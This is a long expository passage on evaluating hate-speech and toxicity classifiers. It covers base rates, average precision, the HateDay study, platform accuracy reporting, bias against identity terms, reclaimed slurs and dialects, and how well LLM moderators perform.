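Most test sets contain far more abuse than real traffic. About 69 percent of HateCheck's cases are hateful, and 30 percent of the Bluesky posts that Mazzoni and Failla used are unsafe, whereas under 1 percent of Wikipedia comments were personal attacks. A tester can use the formula to correct for this, but only if the acceptable comments in the test set resemble those on the site. Those in the test set are often harder to classify. General-purpose LLMs wrongly flagged 33 percent of acceptable texts, on average, in *Safety-Flag* (2026), a benchmark that includes harmless remarks people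 make about themselves. At that rate, even an LLM that caught all the abuse would have a precision of 3 percent on a site where 1 percent of comments are abusive. Precision is probably higher on real sites, since most comments there look nothing like abuse.

Accuracy, the share of all decisions that are right, is almost useless when abuse is rare. *Simulating Hate Speech Cascades with Multi-LLM Agents* (2026) checked GPT-4o on 133 Bluesky posts and found it 97.7 percent accurate. Only three of the posts were hateful, and GPT-4o missed two of them and wrongly flagged a satirical post. A program that flagged nothing would have been equally accurate, because 130 of the 133 posts were not hateful.

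### Average precision

Researchers often summarise a classifier's performance on rare abuse with average precision. To calculate it, they rank the comments from highest to lowest score. At each abusive comment, they calculate precision, the share of comments down to that point that are abusive. Average precision is the mean of those figures. It is also the area under a curve that plots precision against recall.

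The seven comments used earlier to explain AUC show how it differs from average precision. Three abusive comments scored 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and four acceptable ones scored 0.8, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. Ranked by score, the abusive comments come first, third and fourth, so the precision at each is 1/1, 2/3 and 3/4, and average precision is 81 percent. If each acceptable comment were replaced by 100 with the same score, AUC would stay at 83 percent. But a moderator reading down the list would meet 100 acceptable comments between the first abusive comment and the second. The precisions would become 1/1, 2/102 and 3/103, and average precision would fall to 35 percent.

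Average precision therefore reflects the moderator's workload in a way that AUC does not. Unlike AUC, it also has a baseline that depends on how common abuse is. Saito and Rehmsmeier (2015), in *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot*, point out that a random ranking has an average precision equal to the share of positives, which here are abusive comments. A random ranking would score 50 percent on an evenly split test set and 1 percent on a site where 1 percent of comments are abusive.

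McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, dispute the common advice to prefer average precision whenever positives are rare. They prove that swapping two adjacent comments that are in the wrong order raises AUC by the same amount anywhere in the ranking, but raises average precision more near the top. They argue that the choice of metric should depend on which mistakes matter. Average precision suits a forum whose moderators read only the highest-scoring comments. It is less well suited to a site searching for death threats, because a threat ranked far down the list hardly affects average precision. Choosing between models by average precision can also favour improvements for groups in which positives are more common.

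### HateDay

*HATEDAY* (Tonneau, Liu and colleagues, 2024) reports tests of classifiers on randomly sampled tweets, so that hate speech was as rare in the test as on Twitter. The researchers started with about 375 million tweets, nearly everything posted in the 24 hours from 21 September 2022. After removing retweets, they drew 20,000 tweets for each of eight languages and for each of four countries where Twitter users mainly write in English: India, Kenya, Nigeria and the United States. Three raters followed detailed guidelines to label each of the 240,000 tweets as hateful, offensive or neutral, and the majority label was used.

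Hate speech made up 0.7 percent of tweets on average, ranging from 0.2 percent in Kenya to 1.7 percent in India. The researchers tested Perspective's identity attack score, open-source classifiers for each language or country, and two LLMs with 8 billion parameters. They compared average precision on these tweets with results on existing academic datasets and HateCheck's functional tests. The table gives average precision in percent, averaged over the languages and countries tested.

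| | Functional tests | Academic datasets | HateDay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perspective | 95 | 46 | 18 |
| Best open-source classifier for each sample | 86 | 47 | 11 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 84 | 34 | 5 |
| Aya 23 8B | 84 | 34 | 4 |
| All | 87.2 | 40 | 9.4 |

The best classifier could not reach both precision and recall above 50 percent at the same threshold in any of the twelve samples. Results varied widely between languages and countries, and were generally worse for non-European languages.

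Much of the fall from 87.2 to 9.4 percent would have happened even if the classifiers separated hateful from acceptable text equally well in both datasets, because average precision depends on the share of text that is hateful. A random ranking would get about 69 percent on the English HateCheck and 0.7 percent on the average HateDay sample of real tweets. *Wolff-Parkinson-White Detection at 471:1 Class Imbalance* (2026), a study of screening for a heart condition, warns against comparing average precision between datasets with different shares of positives. The 9.4 percent figure is still the relevant one for a site deciding whether to act on a classifier's flags.

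Rarity isn't the only thing that affects accuracy. On the same Nigerian tweets, a classifier trained for Nigerian Twitter had an average precision of 30.9 percent, while Perspective had 8.6 percent. Some of that gap may come from the definition of hate, since the Nigerian classifier's training labels and HateDay's guidelines had a common origin.

### Why the classifiers ranked tweets badly

The classifiers often mistook offensive tweets, such as insults that don't target a group, for hateful ones. Offensive tweets were between 2.5 and 19 times as common as hateful ones, depending on the sample. On average, they made up 32 percent of a sample's 50 highest-scoring tweets, and in several samples they outnumbered the hateful tweets in that top 50. This confusion matters less on a test set with plenty of hate speech than on real traffic, where even a small share of the offensive tweets can outnumber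 all the hateful ones.

Many high-scoring neutral tweets mentioned hate speech without endorsing it. In one, the user asked whether the person who had called Ukrainians "subhumans" was a political scientist. Others were replies that might have been hateful, but raters could not judge them without the rest of the conversation.

Tonneau and colleagues also argue that training data cover the wrong targets. In two thirds of the samples, political groups were a much more common target of hate than in academic datasets, and they were the target of up to 66 percent of the hate in German tweets. Hate against political groups was also over-represented among the tweets the classifiers missed. Across the twelve samples, average precision was higher when the targets in academic datasets more closely matched those on Twitter (a correlation of 0.76), but it did not rise significantly with the amount of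 labelled data.

This suggests that developers would gain more from covering neglected targets than from collecting more examples of familiar ones. But there were only twelve samples, and the share of hate speech differed between them. India had both a good match of targets and the most hate speech, and more hate speech by itself raises average precision. HateDay also counts "Greens are vermin" as hateful, while many definitions of hate speech don't protect political groups, so a classifier that misses such a tweet may be following its own definition.

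Some of the estimates are also imprecise. The Indian sample contained only 430 hateful tweets and the Kenyan one 31. Perspective's result for Kenya was therefore 9.1 percent, give or take 6.1 points. All the tweets came from one platform on one day. The study covered only publicly available models. Platforms can also use private models, a writer's history and reports from other users.

The LLM results are weak evidence about current LLM moderators. Both models were small, dated from 2024, and received no definition of hate speech. The researchers asked each model three times whether a tweet was hateful and used the share of "hateful" answers as its score. Each tweet could therefore get only one of four scores, too few to rank 20,000 tweets finely.

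### A stronger LLM on the same day's tweets

Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues (2026), largely the same team, studied tweets from that day again with a larger sample and a stronger LLM, GPT-5.1. They used a narrower definition, based on Twitter's own policy, which did not list political groups as protected. Of 240,000 randomly chosen tweets in the eight languages, 706 (0.29 percent) were hateful.

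GPT-5.1's very low precision may have been partly due to its instructions, which said that hate speech often includes "subtle or implicit negativity" toward a group, whereas the raters' definition required a direct attack or the promotion of violence. The raters also agreed only moderately (Fleiss' kappa 0.50), so some of the model's apparent errors were probably defensible. A better prompt or a newer model might well do better. But with 0.29 percent of tweets hateful and a recall of 90 percent, even 50 percent precision requires a false positive rate below about 0.26 percent.

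Perspective was the best conventional classifier in every language, with average precision ranging from 2 to 31 percent. The narrower definition did not obviously improve on the results in HateDay, but hate speech was also rarer under that definition, which lowers average precision.

The classifiers were much better at narrowing down which tweets might be hateful. About half of the hateful tweets were in the top 3.2 percent by score. In a million tweets with 2,900 hateful ones, the top 32,000 would include roughly 1,450 of them, a precision of about 4.5 percent. Removing all 32,000 would be indefensible, but a moderator reading them would find hate about 16 times as often as in tweets picked at random. HateDay estimates that people would still have to read a large number of tweets.

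Word lists have the same difficulty with rare abuse. The researchers searched the whole day's tweets for nine phrases that call for killing Jews, Muslims or black people, chosen because their meaning seemed unmistakable. They found 90 matches and judged only five to be real violent hate speech, a precision of 6 percent. Presumably many of the others quoted or condemned the phrases. Twitter may also have removed some real threats in the roughly ten minutes between posting and collection.

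### Error rates that platforms publish

Platforms can test their systems on their own traffic, but the figures they publish are hard to interpret. The Digital Services Act, the European Union's main law on online platforms, requires them to report on the accuracy of their automated moderation. Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026), in *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*, examined the first reports to follow a common template, which cover eight large platforms in the second half of 2025. The template includes accuracy, precision and recall, overall and by language. Many platforms did not give the figures by language, and X gave them for only seven languages.

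The law does not define accuracy, according to *Accounting for Trust and Safety* (Agarwal, Sohi and Cornelison, 2026). Different definitions can give very different results. The classifier at the start of this section makes the right decision on 949,500 of 1,000,000 comments, so its operator could report an accuracy of 95 percent. If the operator counted only removed comments, the figure would be 15 percent.

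Agarwal and colleagues at Meta explain that platforms typically estimate precision by having experts check a random sample of removals. The experts use the same rulebook and tools as the system they are checking, so they can miss errors in the rulebook. Agarwal and colleagues propose comparing the result with successful appeals. If a platform removes 1,000,000 posts and restores 47,000 of them on appeal, at least 4.7 percent of the removals were wrong by its own standard, unless it restored some posts for other reasons, such as goodwill or new evidence. A platform that had promised an error rate of at most 3 percent would have broken its promise unless those other reasons accounted for more than 36 percent of the reversals.

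Appeals can show that a system is worse than the platform says, but a low number of appeals doesn't show that it works well, because many people never appeal. The paper also applies the proposal only to invented numbers, not to Meta's records.

Recall is harder to measure, because the missed abuse is scattered among the unflagged comments. Suppose a site flags 1,000 of 100,000 comments and finds that 200 of the flags are correct. Reviewers then label 1,000 of the 99,000 unflagged comments and find three abusive ones. That implies about 297 missed comments and a recall of 40 percent. But with a count of only three, the true number missed could plausibly be anywhere from about 60 to 870, which puts recall between 19 and 77 percent.

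A site can get a better estimate of how common violations are from the same number of labels by sampling high-scoring comments more often and then giving each one less weight in the total. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) describes a system that does this every day, using an LLM to label the sample. If 0.3 percent of comments break the rules and the LLM wrongly labels 1 percent of the rest as violations, most of the violations it counts will be false unless the site corrects for the error.

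Outsiders have occasionally measured how much abuse a platform removes. Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues looked up the tweets in their sample five months later and found that 20 percent of the hateful ones had gone, including those that users had deleted themselves. Twitter had suspended the accounts that posted 9 percent of the hateful tweets. Hateful tweets were no more likely to have disappeared than other tweets. These figures reflect decisions by both Twitter's staff and its software, and they leave out anything removed in the first ten minutes. The only earlier estimate the researchers could find, for Facebook in 2021, was that 5 percent of hate speech was removed.

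## Do identity words and reclaimed slurs raise the score?

Identity words and reclaimed slurs can both raise the score. A toxicity classifier often scores a harmless comment higher because the comment names a group that people frequently insult. Slurs also tend to raise the score, even when members of the group use them among friends or when someone repeats one to condemn it.

### How a harmless word becomes a sign of abuse

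In an early study of the problem, *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification* (2017), Jigsaw's own researchers Dixon, Li and colleagues reported that classifiers trained on Wikipedia comments gave unreasonably high toxicity scores to sentences such as "I am a gay man". They traced the error to the training data, where "gay" appeared in 3 percent of toxic comments but only 0.5 percent of all comments.

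The paper's figures allow a rough estimate of how many comments containing each word were toxic. The training set had 127,820 comments, of which 640 contained "gay". If 9.6 percent of the training set was toxic, as in the test set from the same source, about 370 of those 640 comments were toxic, or 58 percent.

| Word | Share of toxic comments containing it | Share of all comments containing it | Estimated share of comments with the word that were toxic |
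|---|---|---|---|
| gay | 3% | 0.5% | 58% |
| queer | 0.3% | 0.06% | 48% |
| homosexual | 0.8% | 0.2% | 38% |
| muslim | 0.2% | 0.1% | 19% |
| white | 0.9% | 0.7% | 12% |
| black | 0.7% | 0.6% | 11% |

During training, each toxic comment containing "gay" raises the word's weight, and too few harmless comments contain it to lower the weight again. Suppose the simple classifier described earlier gave "gay" a weight of 2.5, the same as "idiot". "I am a gay man" would score 0.38 instead of 0.05. "You and your gay friends are welcome" would score 0.57 and cross the threshold.

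Dixon and colleagues tested neural networks, which can take the surrounding words into account. But the training data had so few harmless uses of "gay" that ignoring the context caused few errors, so the networks didn't learn to use it. The problem was worst in short comments, which were more often toxic than longer ones and gave the classifier few other words to use.

The association between identity words and toxicity is real, so the bias is hard to dismiss as a simple mistake. Borkan, Dixon and colleagues (2019), in *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification*, found that 28 percent of online comments mentioning gay people were toxic, compared with 8 percent of all comments. Without any other information about a comment, a classifier would be right to score it higher for mentioning gay people. But the other 72 percent of these comments were not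 toxic, and scoring them too high harms the people who wrote them.

### Measuring bias against one group

AUC, the chance that a toxic comment outscores a harmless one, can miss this bias completely. If every comment about a group scores 0.2 too high, the toxic ones still outrank the harmless ones, so the AUC for that group's comments looks fine. Borkan and colleagues therefore compare comments that mention the group with comments that don't, which they call the background. They define three versions of AUC:

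- Subgroup AUC compares toxic and harmless comments that all mention the group. A low value means that the classifier can't tell them apart.
- BPSN AUC (background positive, subgroup negative) compares toxic comments that don't mention the group with harmless ones that do. A low value means that harmless comments about the group are likely to be false positives.
- BNSP AUC (background negative, subgroup positive) compares harmless comments that don't mention the group with toxic ones that do. A low value means that the classifier is likely to miss attacks on the group.

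Here is an invented example with eight comments.

| | Mentions the group | Doesn't mention it |
|---|---|---|
| Toxic | 0.9, 0.8 | 0.7, 0.5 |
| Harmless | 0.6, 0.4 | 0.2, 0.1 |

The BPSN AUC is the share of pairs in which a toxic comment on the right scores higher than a harmless one on the left. The toxic comment at 0.7 scores higher than both harmless ones. The toxic comment at 0.5 scores higher than the harmless one at 0.4 but not the one at 0.6. The toxic comment therefore scores higher in three of the four pairs, so the BPSN AUC is 0.75, or 75 percent. The other two measures are both 100 percent.

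No single threshold correctly sorts all eight comments. With a threshold of 0.5, the site catches every toxic comment but also flags the harmless one that scored 0.6. With a threshold of 0.65, it leaves that comment alone but misses the toxic one that scored 0.5.

A classifier can also favour one group without scoring any toxic comment below a harmless one. Borkan and colleagues detect this with the average equality gap. For harmless comments, the gap is the probability that a comment mentioning the group scores higher than one that doesn't, minus 0.5. It ranges from −0.5 to 0.5, and 0 is ideal. In the example it is 0.5, because both harmless comments that mention the group score higher than both that don't.

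They applied these measures to Perspective using 77,000 sentences, half of them toxic, made from templates such as "I am a [group] person, ask me anything" and "I hate all [group]". For each identity word, the background was the sentences that named other groups. These are the results for the first version of Perspective.

| Word | Subgroup AUC | BPSN AUC | BNSP AUC | Equality gap, harmless sentences |
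|---|---|---|---|---|
| homosexual | 98% | 43% | 100% | 0.50 |
| gay | 98% | 57% | 100% | 0.48 |
| lesbian | 99% | 67% | 100% | 0.47 |
| transgender | 99% | 93% | 98% | 0.41 |
| black | 100% | 99% | 98% | 0.26 |
| straight | 100% | 100% | 94% | −0.26 |

A harmless sentence containing "homosexual" scored higher than a toxic sentence about another group more often than not. "Black" had a milder effect, in that harmless sentences with the word usually scored higher than harmless sentences about other groups, but hardly ever higher than toxic ones. By the sixth version, after Jigsaw had added harmless examples to the training data, the BPSN AUC had risen to 91 percent for "homosexual" and 84 percent for "gay". This metric is the share of pairs in which a toxic sentence about another group scores higher than a harmless sentence containing the word.

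Template sentences are much simpler than real comments, so Borkan and colleagues also had people label the groups mentioned in 450,000 online comments. This picked up phrases like "same-sex marriage" that a search for identity words would miss. The bias was larger on these comments than on the templates. It was strongest for comments about black, Jewish, and gay or lesbian people, and weakest for those about men, Christians and Asian people. In short comments about gay people, the scores that the classifier's first version gave to toxic and harmless comments overlapped almost entirely.

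All these measures assume that the human labels are right, so they can't reveal a bias that the classifier shares with the raters.

### Bias in other classifiers

According to Hartmann and colleagues, a 2021 study of drag performers' tweets by Dias Oliva and colleagues found that Perspective flagged too much LGBTQ speech. *Social Biases in NLP Models as Barriers for Persons with Disabilities* (2020) describes bias in two language-processing models when a text mentions disability. The bias was stronger or weaker depending on how the text mentioned disability. The paper's analysis of a public collection of comments suggested that the training data were the likely cause. *Identification of Bias Against People with Disabilities in Sentiment Analysis* (2021) reports a similar negative bias in toxicity tools, based on Reddit and Twitter discussions about disabled people.

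Hartmann and colleagues audited five commercial services and broke down the results for eight groups. They used pinned AUC, which measures how well a service ranks toxic comments above non-toxic ones in a sample where half the comments are about one group and half come from the whole dataset. The table gives the results for six of the groups on Civil Comments, in percent.

| Service | Latino | Women | Jewish | Muslim | Black | LGBTQ |
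|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 95 | 95 | 91 | 89 | 86 | 85 |
| Google | 73 | 61 | 58 | 57 | 66 | 60 |
| Microsoft | 64 | 73 | 67 | 63 | 58 | 60 |
| OpenAI | 87 | 79 | 77 | 74 | 73 | 72 |
| Perspective | 98 | 94 | 93 | 89 | 87 | 86 |

Four of the five services did worst on comments about black and LGBTQ people. Google's service did worst on comments about disabled people, with a pinned AUC of 45 percent, which is below chance. This measure can mislead when toxicity rates differ between groups, but the audit used equal numbers of hateful and acceptable texts for each group, so this is less of a worry here.

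Google's raw counts often show whether it flagged too much or too little, which a low pinned AUC can't show. On ToxiGen, the dataset of mostly machine-written implicit hate, Google flagged 385 of 400 texts about Jewish people. Only 200 of the 400 were hateful, so it wrongly flagged at least 185 acceptable texts.

Hartmann and colleagues ran a word-swap test to rule out the possibility that comments about one group are harder to judge than comments about another. They replaced a word for a majority group in a sentence with a word for a minority group and compared the two scores. They used 34 pairs of words in 25,738 pairs of template sentences and 9,190 pairs of sentences based on real posts.

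"Gay" raised the score by 0.24 on average, enough to take a sentence from 0.5 to 0.74, past a typical threshold of 0.7. "LGBTQ+" raised it by only 0.05. Every service scored words for LGBTQ people higher than the corresponding majority terms in every sample. The effect was small for women and black people, and words for Latino people mostly scored lower than "white". OpenAI's service seemed the least biased.

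The small effect for black people is surprising, given how poorly the services handled comments about them. Identity words can't explain most of that, but slurs, dialect or more ambiguous comments might.

The auditors also read 928 false positives and classified the cause of each, using SHAP, a method that estimates how much each word adds to a score. An identity word in an otherwise neutral sentence seemed to cause 27 percent of Microsoft's false positives, 20 percent of Amazon's, 18 percent of Google's and 15 percent of OpenAI's, but only 6 percent of Perspective's. Agreement between the readers was moderate (kappa 0.61), so small differences between services mean little.

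Perspective's low figure fits the results of the 2020 HateCheck tests. According to Hartmann and colleagues, Perspective sometimes flagged too much content about particular groups in those tests but showed no systematic bias against any of them. Jigsaw had apparently reduced the problem it discovered in 2017, at least in simple sentences. Slurs were a bigger weakness, accounting for 23 percent of Perspective's false positives in the audit.

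### Reclaimed slurs

A reclaimed slur is one that members of the targeted group use in a friendly or proud sense. Perspective wrongly flagged most of the reclaimed slurs in the HateCheck test, and Twitch's AutoMod blocked most harmless uses of sensitive words. But both results depend on the assumption that everyone would accept these uses.

For *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)*, Chance, Pattichis and colleagues (2026) collected 300 posts, 100 for each of three slurs: the n-word, the homophobic f-word and the b-word. Between six and nine people from the group targeted by the slur read each post. These readers said whether they would want a moderation model to report it as hate speech if the writer belonged to their group, and again if the writer didn't.

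The researchers compared the share who said yes with Perspective's identity attack score. The table shows the average gap between the two.

| Slur | If the writer belongs to the group | If the writer doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| n-word | 0.42 | 0.14 |
| f-word | 0.31 | 0.30 |
| b-word | 0.18 | 0.22 |

Perspective gave each post a single score, so the two columns differ only because people's answers changed depending on the writer's identity. For posts containing the n-word, the score was close to what black readers wanted if an outsider had written the post, and far from what they wanted if another black person had. None of these posts scored below 0.40. Perspective's scores aren't true probabilities, so the exact size of each gap means little, but the contrast between the columns is informative.

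A classifier given only the text can't match both sets of answers. The answer often depends on who wrote the comment, which may not be clear from the text.

Knowing the writer's identity wouldn't settle every case either. Chance and colleagues measured how far participants agreed on whether to report a post by a member of the group. Krippendorff's alpha, which can be read much like kappa, was between 0.17 and 0.20 for the three slurs. The participants came from networks for AI researchers, so they don't represent their communities, but even these fairly similar people disagreed widely. If a site asks a few members of a group to label its data, others in the group may therefore object to the labels.

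Some of the largest gaps did not involve anyone reclaiming a slur. Perspective gave high scores to a post about smoking 20 cigarettes at once, because the writer used the British slang word for them, and to a post that paraphrased song lyrics.

### Counterspeech

Counterspeech, which answers or condemns abuse, causes errors for a similar reason. People often repeat an abusive phrase to object to it, and the phrase raises the score more than the objection lowers it. In one post collected by Chance and colleagues, the writer strung together several slurs to mock the people who use them, then told those people off. Perspective's score for the post was 0.62 higher than the share of readers who wanted it reported.

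Perspective wrongly flagged most of HateCheck's counterspeech (speech that challenges abuse), and other services make the same mistake. In the commercial audit, counterspeech made up 6 to 9 percent of each service's false positives. These figures don't show how often the services flag counterspeech, because they are shares of all false positives.

Context could help more with quoted comments than with reclaimed slurs, because a classifier given the comment being answered may be able to detect that the reply quotes it, without any information about the writer.

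### Do LLM moderators repeat the error?

Identity words and reclaimed slurs do raise the score in the LLMs tested so far, although the tests mostly involve older models. In *Policy Over Purpose*, Chance and Chang (2026) tested four general-purpose LLMs and four models designed for moderation on the same 300 posts, with Perspective for comparison. Where possible, they asked the model whether the slur in each post was reclaimed or derogatory. For models that can only flag a text, they counted a flag as "derogatory".

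No model agreed well with the majority of human readers, with kappa ranging from −0.10 to 0.30 across all the posts. About 59 percent of the posts were reclaimed uses, so labeling every post "reclaimed" would have been right about that often. Only GPT-4o and OpenAI's moderation model did better, and only when the researchers added definitions to the prompt. Models designed for moderation were no better overall than general-purpose ones.

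WildGuard, a moderation model from the Allen Institute for AI, flagged every post that reclaimed a slur. Meta's Llama Guard 3 also flagged reclaimed uses of the n-word and f-word at high rates. Both are guard models, which developers build mainly for chatbots.

Some of the disagreement comes from the design of the test. The human labels are based on the assumption that the writer belongs to the group, but the standard prompt didn't include this information for the models. The readers also barely agreed on which uses were reclaimed, with agreement (alpha) of 0.21 for the b-word, 0.10 for the f-word and −0.03 for the n-word.

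The models also did best on the b-word and worst on the n-word. Chance and Chang conclude that the systems fail most on language reclaimed in black communities. That may be true, but the kappa scores are weak evidence for it. If readers agree no better than chance, another six people might produce a different majority, and no model can reliably match such unstable labels. WildGuard's result is more convincing because the model flagged almost everything, so different labels would hardly have changed the result.

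Chance and Chang then tried a prompt that defined reclaimed and derogatory uses and asked the model to assume that the writer belonged to the group. This helped GPT-4o and Google's Gemma 2 but made Llama 3 worse. For ShieldGemma, another Google model, they added a line to the policy saying that reclaimed language was not a violation. The model's estimated probability of a violation fell by an average of 0.13 for reclaimed uses and 0.06 for derogatory ones. On n-word posts, it fell by 0.15 and 0.13. The added line mostly made ShieldGemma more lenient and did little to help it distinguish the two uses.

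The general-purpose models in this audit include GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 2, all from 2024. Current models may well interpret context better, and the audit can't show whether they still make these errors. But even a better model has no information about who wrote a comment unless the site supplies it, and some recent models overreact to harmless words, as Claude Haiku 5.5 did with "you".

### Flagged speech and missed attacks

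Bias can lead a site to flag harmless comments by members of a group, which shows up as a high false positive rate or a low BPSN AUC. It can also lead the site to miss attacks on the group's members, which shows up as low recall or a low BNSP AUC.

The commercial audit found that the services flagged too many acceptable comments about black, LGBTQ, Jewish and Muslim people. Most of them also missed much of the hate against disabled people, and Microsoft's service was especially likely to miss hate against Asian and Latino people. Hartmann and colleagues suggest that the training data contain too few attacks on disabled, Asian and Latino people. This would also explain why words for Latino people scored lower than "white".

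A classifier that relies on identity words can give harmless comments higher scores for containing them and miss attacks that avoid them. About 15 percent of the hateful texts that Amazon's service missed referred to their target by a term the service apparently didn't recognise. Both errors affected LGBTQ people, since the services flagged harmless uses of "gay" and missed implicit hate. Changing the threshold reduces one error only by increasing the other.

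Template tests can understate the second harm. The first version of Perspective had a BNSP AUC of at least 94 percent for every word in the table above, which suggests it rarely missed attacks. But the toxic templates were openly hostile sentences like "I hate all [group]". An insinuation about the same group might have scored much lower.

The effect of a false positive also depends on what the site does with the score. If the site removes everything above the threshold, people who write about being gay lose their comments. Dixon and colleagues point out that if moderators instead check every comment before publication, starting with the highest scores, harmless comments containing "gay" would appear sooner than lower-scoring comments.

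### Word lists can silence the same groups

A word list can remove harmless posts even though it isn't trained on data. If it contains a slur, it blocks reclaimed uses and counterspeech along with attacks. It can also remove discussion of a group because such discussion often includes a listed word.

C4 is a large collection of web pages that Google used to train language models. Its creators removed every page containing a word from the "List of Dirty, Naughty, Obscene, or Otherwise Bad Words", which was originally meant to keep such words out of a search engine's suggestions. The list includes slurs, but also the word "sex".

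In *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (2021), Dodge, Sap and colleagues examined the pages the word list had removed, which cut the collection from 395 million pages to 365 million. They sorted a sample of 100,000 removed pages into 50 clusters by topic. Only 16 clusters, containing 31 percent of the sampled pages, were largely sexual. Other clusters covered science, medicine, health, law and politics.

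Pages that mentioned a sexual orientation were more likely to be removed than pages that mentioned a race or ethnicity. The researchers read 50 of the removed pages that mentioned "lesbian" or "gay" and found that 22 percent of the "lesbian" pages and 36 percent of the "gay" pages were neither offensive nor sexual. Several were about same-sex relationships, including marriage and dating. The sample was small, but it shows how a word list can remove harmless writing about gay people even when "gay" isn't on the list.

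The list also removed an estimated 42 percent of pages in African American English and 32 percent in Hispanic-aligned English, compared with 6.2 percent in White-aligned English. Dodge and colleagues assigned each page to a dialect using a model trained on tweets, which may be less accurate on web pages.

These rates don't carry over directly to a comment section. One listed word was enough to remove a whole page, and a long page is more likely to contain one than a two-line comment. A forum administrator can also remove a word from the list if it causes wrongful blocks. Removing "sex" would probably save many harmless comments about relationships and health, but removing a slur would let through attacks as well as reclaimed uses.

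## Are dialects and languages scored unequally?

Most tests have found that classifiers score dialects and languages unequally. Classifiers trained on public datasets flagged tweets in African American English about twice as often as other tweets, partly because of words that are often friendly or neutral in that dialect. Perspective gave German tweets far higher toxicity scores than English translations of the same tweets. It also gave a Hindi obscenity a low score and the English equivalent a very high one. Researchers have found these gaps easier to measure than to explain, and a gap doesn't always mean the classifier was wrong.

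### African American English

African American English (AAE) is a group of varieties of American English with their own grammar. Many but not all black Americans use it, and so do some other people. Tweets aren't labelled by dialect, so researchers usually infer it with a model that Blodgett and colleagues built in 2016. Blodgett's team matched about 60 million tweets to census figures for the neighbourhoods they came from, and the model learned which words were typical of areas with many black, white, Hispanic or Asian residents. It estimates how much of a new tweet's language fits each group. Researchers call a tweet "white-aligned" if it mostly fits the language of white areas.

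Sap, Card and colleagues (2019), in *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, applied this model to the dataset of about 25,000 labelled tweets containing Hatebase terms, described earlier, and to about 100,000 labelled tweets collected by Founta and colleagues. They trained a neural network on each dataset and tested it on tweets it hadn't seen.

The Hatebase classifier wrongly gave the label "offensive" to 46.3 percent of the AAE tweets that raters hadn't considered offensive, compared with 9.0 percent of the white-aligned ones. The Founta classifier wrongly gave the label "abusive" to 26.0 percent of the AAE tweets that raters hadn't considered abusive and 4.5 percent of the white-aligned ones. It also failed to flag 30.5 percent of the white-aligned tweets that raters had labelled abusive, hateful or spam, but only 4.2 percent of such AAE tweets.

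The 46.3 percent figure probably rests on few tweets. The Hatebase classifier classified 94.3 percent of the AAE tweets correctly, which is possible only if raters had labelled at least seven in eight of the AAE tweets offensive.

Sap and colleagues then ran the classifiers on unlabelled tweets. On average, the Hatebase classifier gave AAE tweets a 38.7 percent probability of being offensive, about twice the 18.5 percent it gave white-aligned tweets. Among tweets by survey participants who had stated their race, the averages were 20.0 percent for black authors and 13.5 percent for white authors, a ratio of about 1.5. Inferred dialect correlated only weakly with self-reported race (0.21), so the twofold gap between dialects does not measure the gap between black and white authors.

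Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019), in *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*, trained simpler classifiers on five datasets. They compared users whose tweets were, on average, at least 80 percent black-aligned or white-aligned. The table shows the share of tweets flagged by each of four classifiers.

| Training data | Label | Black-aligned tweets | White-aligned tweets |
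|---|---|---|---|
| Hatebase tweets | Hate speech | 4.9% | 1.9% |
| Hatebase tweets | Offensive | 17.3% | 6.5% |
| Founta tweets | Hateful | 11.1% | 6.1% |
| Founta tweets | Abusive | 17.8% | 8.0% |
| Tweets labelled by activists | Sexism | 2.3% | 1.2% |
| Tweets labelled by researchers | Harassment | 3.2% | 2.3% |

Feminist and anti-racism activists had labelled one of the datasets, but the classifier trained on it still flagged black-aligned tweets as sexist nearly twice as often as white-aligned tweets. A classifier flagged white-aligned tweets significantly more often in only one comparison, for racism in the fifth dataset, and there it flagged well under 1 percent of either group's tweets.

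### Is the higher flag rate an error?

A classifier might flag one group's tweets more often because they contain more abuse. Sap and colleagues assumed that the average tweet is equally toxic across dialects. Davidson and colleagues expected white-aligned tweets to contain more racist language, since black people are often its targets. But neither team had people label the large collections of tweets used to compare flag rates, so those comparisons can't show how many flags were wrong.

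The false positive rates on labelled tweets depend on the raters' judgments, not on that assumption. If raters mistook friendly AAE tweets for offensive ones, the classifier was counted as correct when it flagged them, and the true false positive rate is higher than the reported one. The rates also depend on what the label means, because a friendly tweet with a swear word in it can count as offensive in the Hatebase dataset without being toxic.

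How researchers collected the tweets also affects the result. AAE is over-represented in the Hatebase dataset because some of the search terms are common in AAE. Davidson and Bhattacharya (2020), in *Examining Racial Bias in an Online Abuse Corpus with Structural Topic Modeling*, sorted the Founta tweets by topic and found that some topics were strongly associated with AAE and disproportionately labelled abusive.

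The correlation between Perspective's toxicity score and AAE varies greatly with the sample. In December 2018, it was 0.31 on the Hatebase tweets and 0.45 on the Founta tweets. It was only 0.06 on 100,000 random tweets, and 0.04 when Sap and colleagues used users' self-reported race. These last two figures may understate the gap, since a correlation tends to be low when one group is much smaller than the other. But they suggest that the search terms behind the Hatebase and Founta datasets account for much of the strong association found there.

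### Swearing or grammar?

Davidson and colleagues tried to separate dialect from vocabulary by comparing only tweets that contained the same word. For the n-word spelled with a final "a", which black Americans typically use without hostility, the Hatebase classifier labelled 57.8 percent of black-aligned tweets and 64.5 percent of white-aligned ones as hate speech. It labelled nearly all the rest offensive, so a site that removed everything flagged would have removed over 99 percent of each group's tweets containing the word. But the word was 15 times as common in black-aligned tweets, so black-aligned users would have lost far more harmless tweets.

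The researchers repeated this with the word "bitch", and the Hatebase classifier again flagged almost every tweet. Counting both labels, this classifier flagged 22.2 percent of black-aligned tweets and 8.4 percent of white-aligned ones, an overall gap of 13.8 percentage points. The two words appeared in about 4 percent of black-aligned tweets and 0.7 percent of white-aligned ones, so as a rough estimate they can explain at most about a quarter of the gap. Other swear words, spelling, grammar or real differences in abuse must explain the rest.

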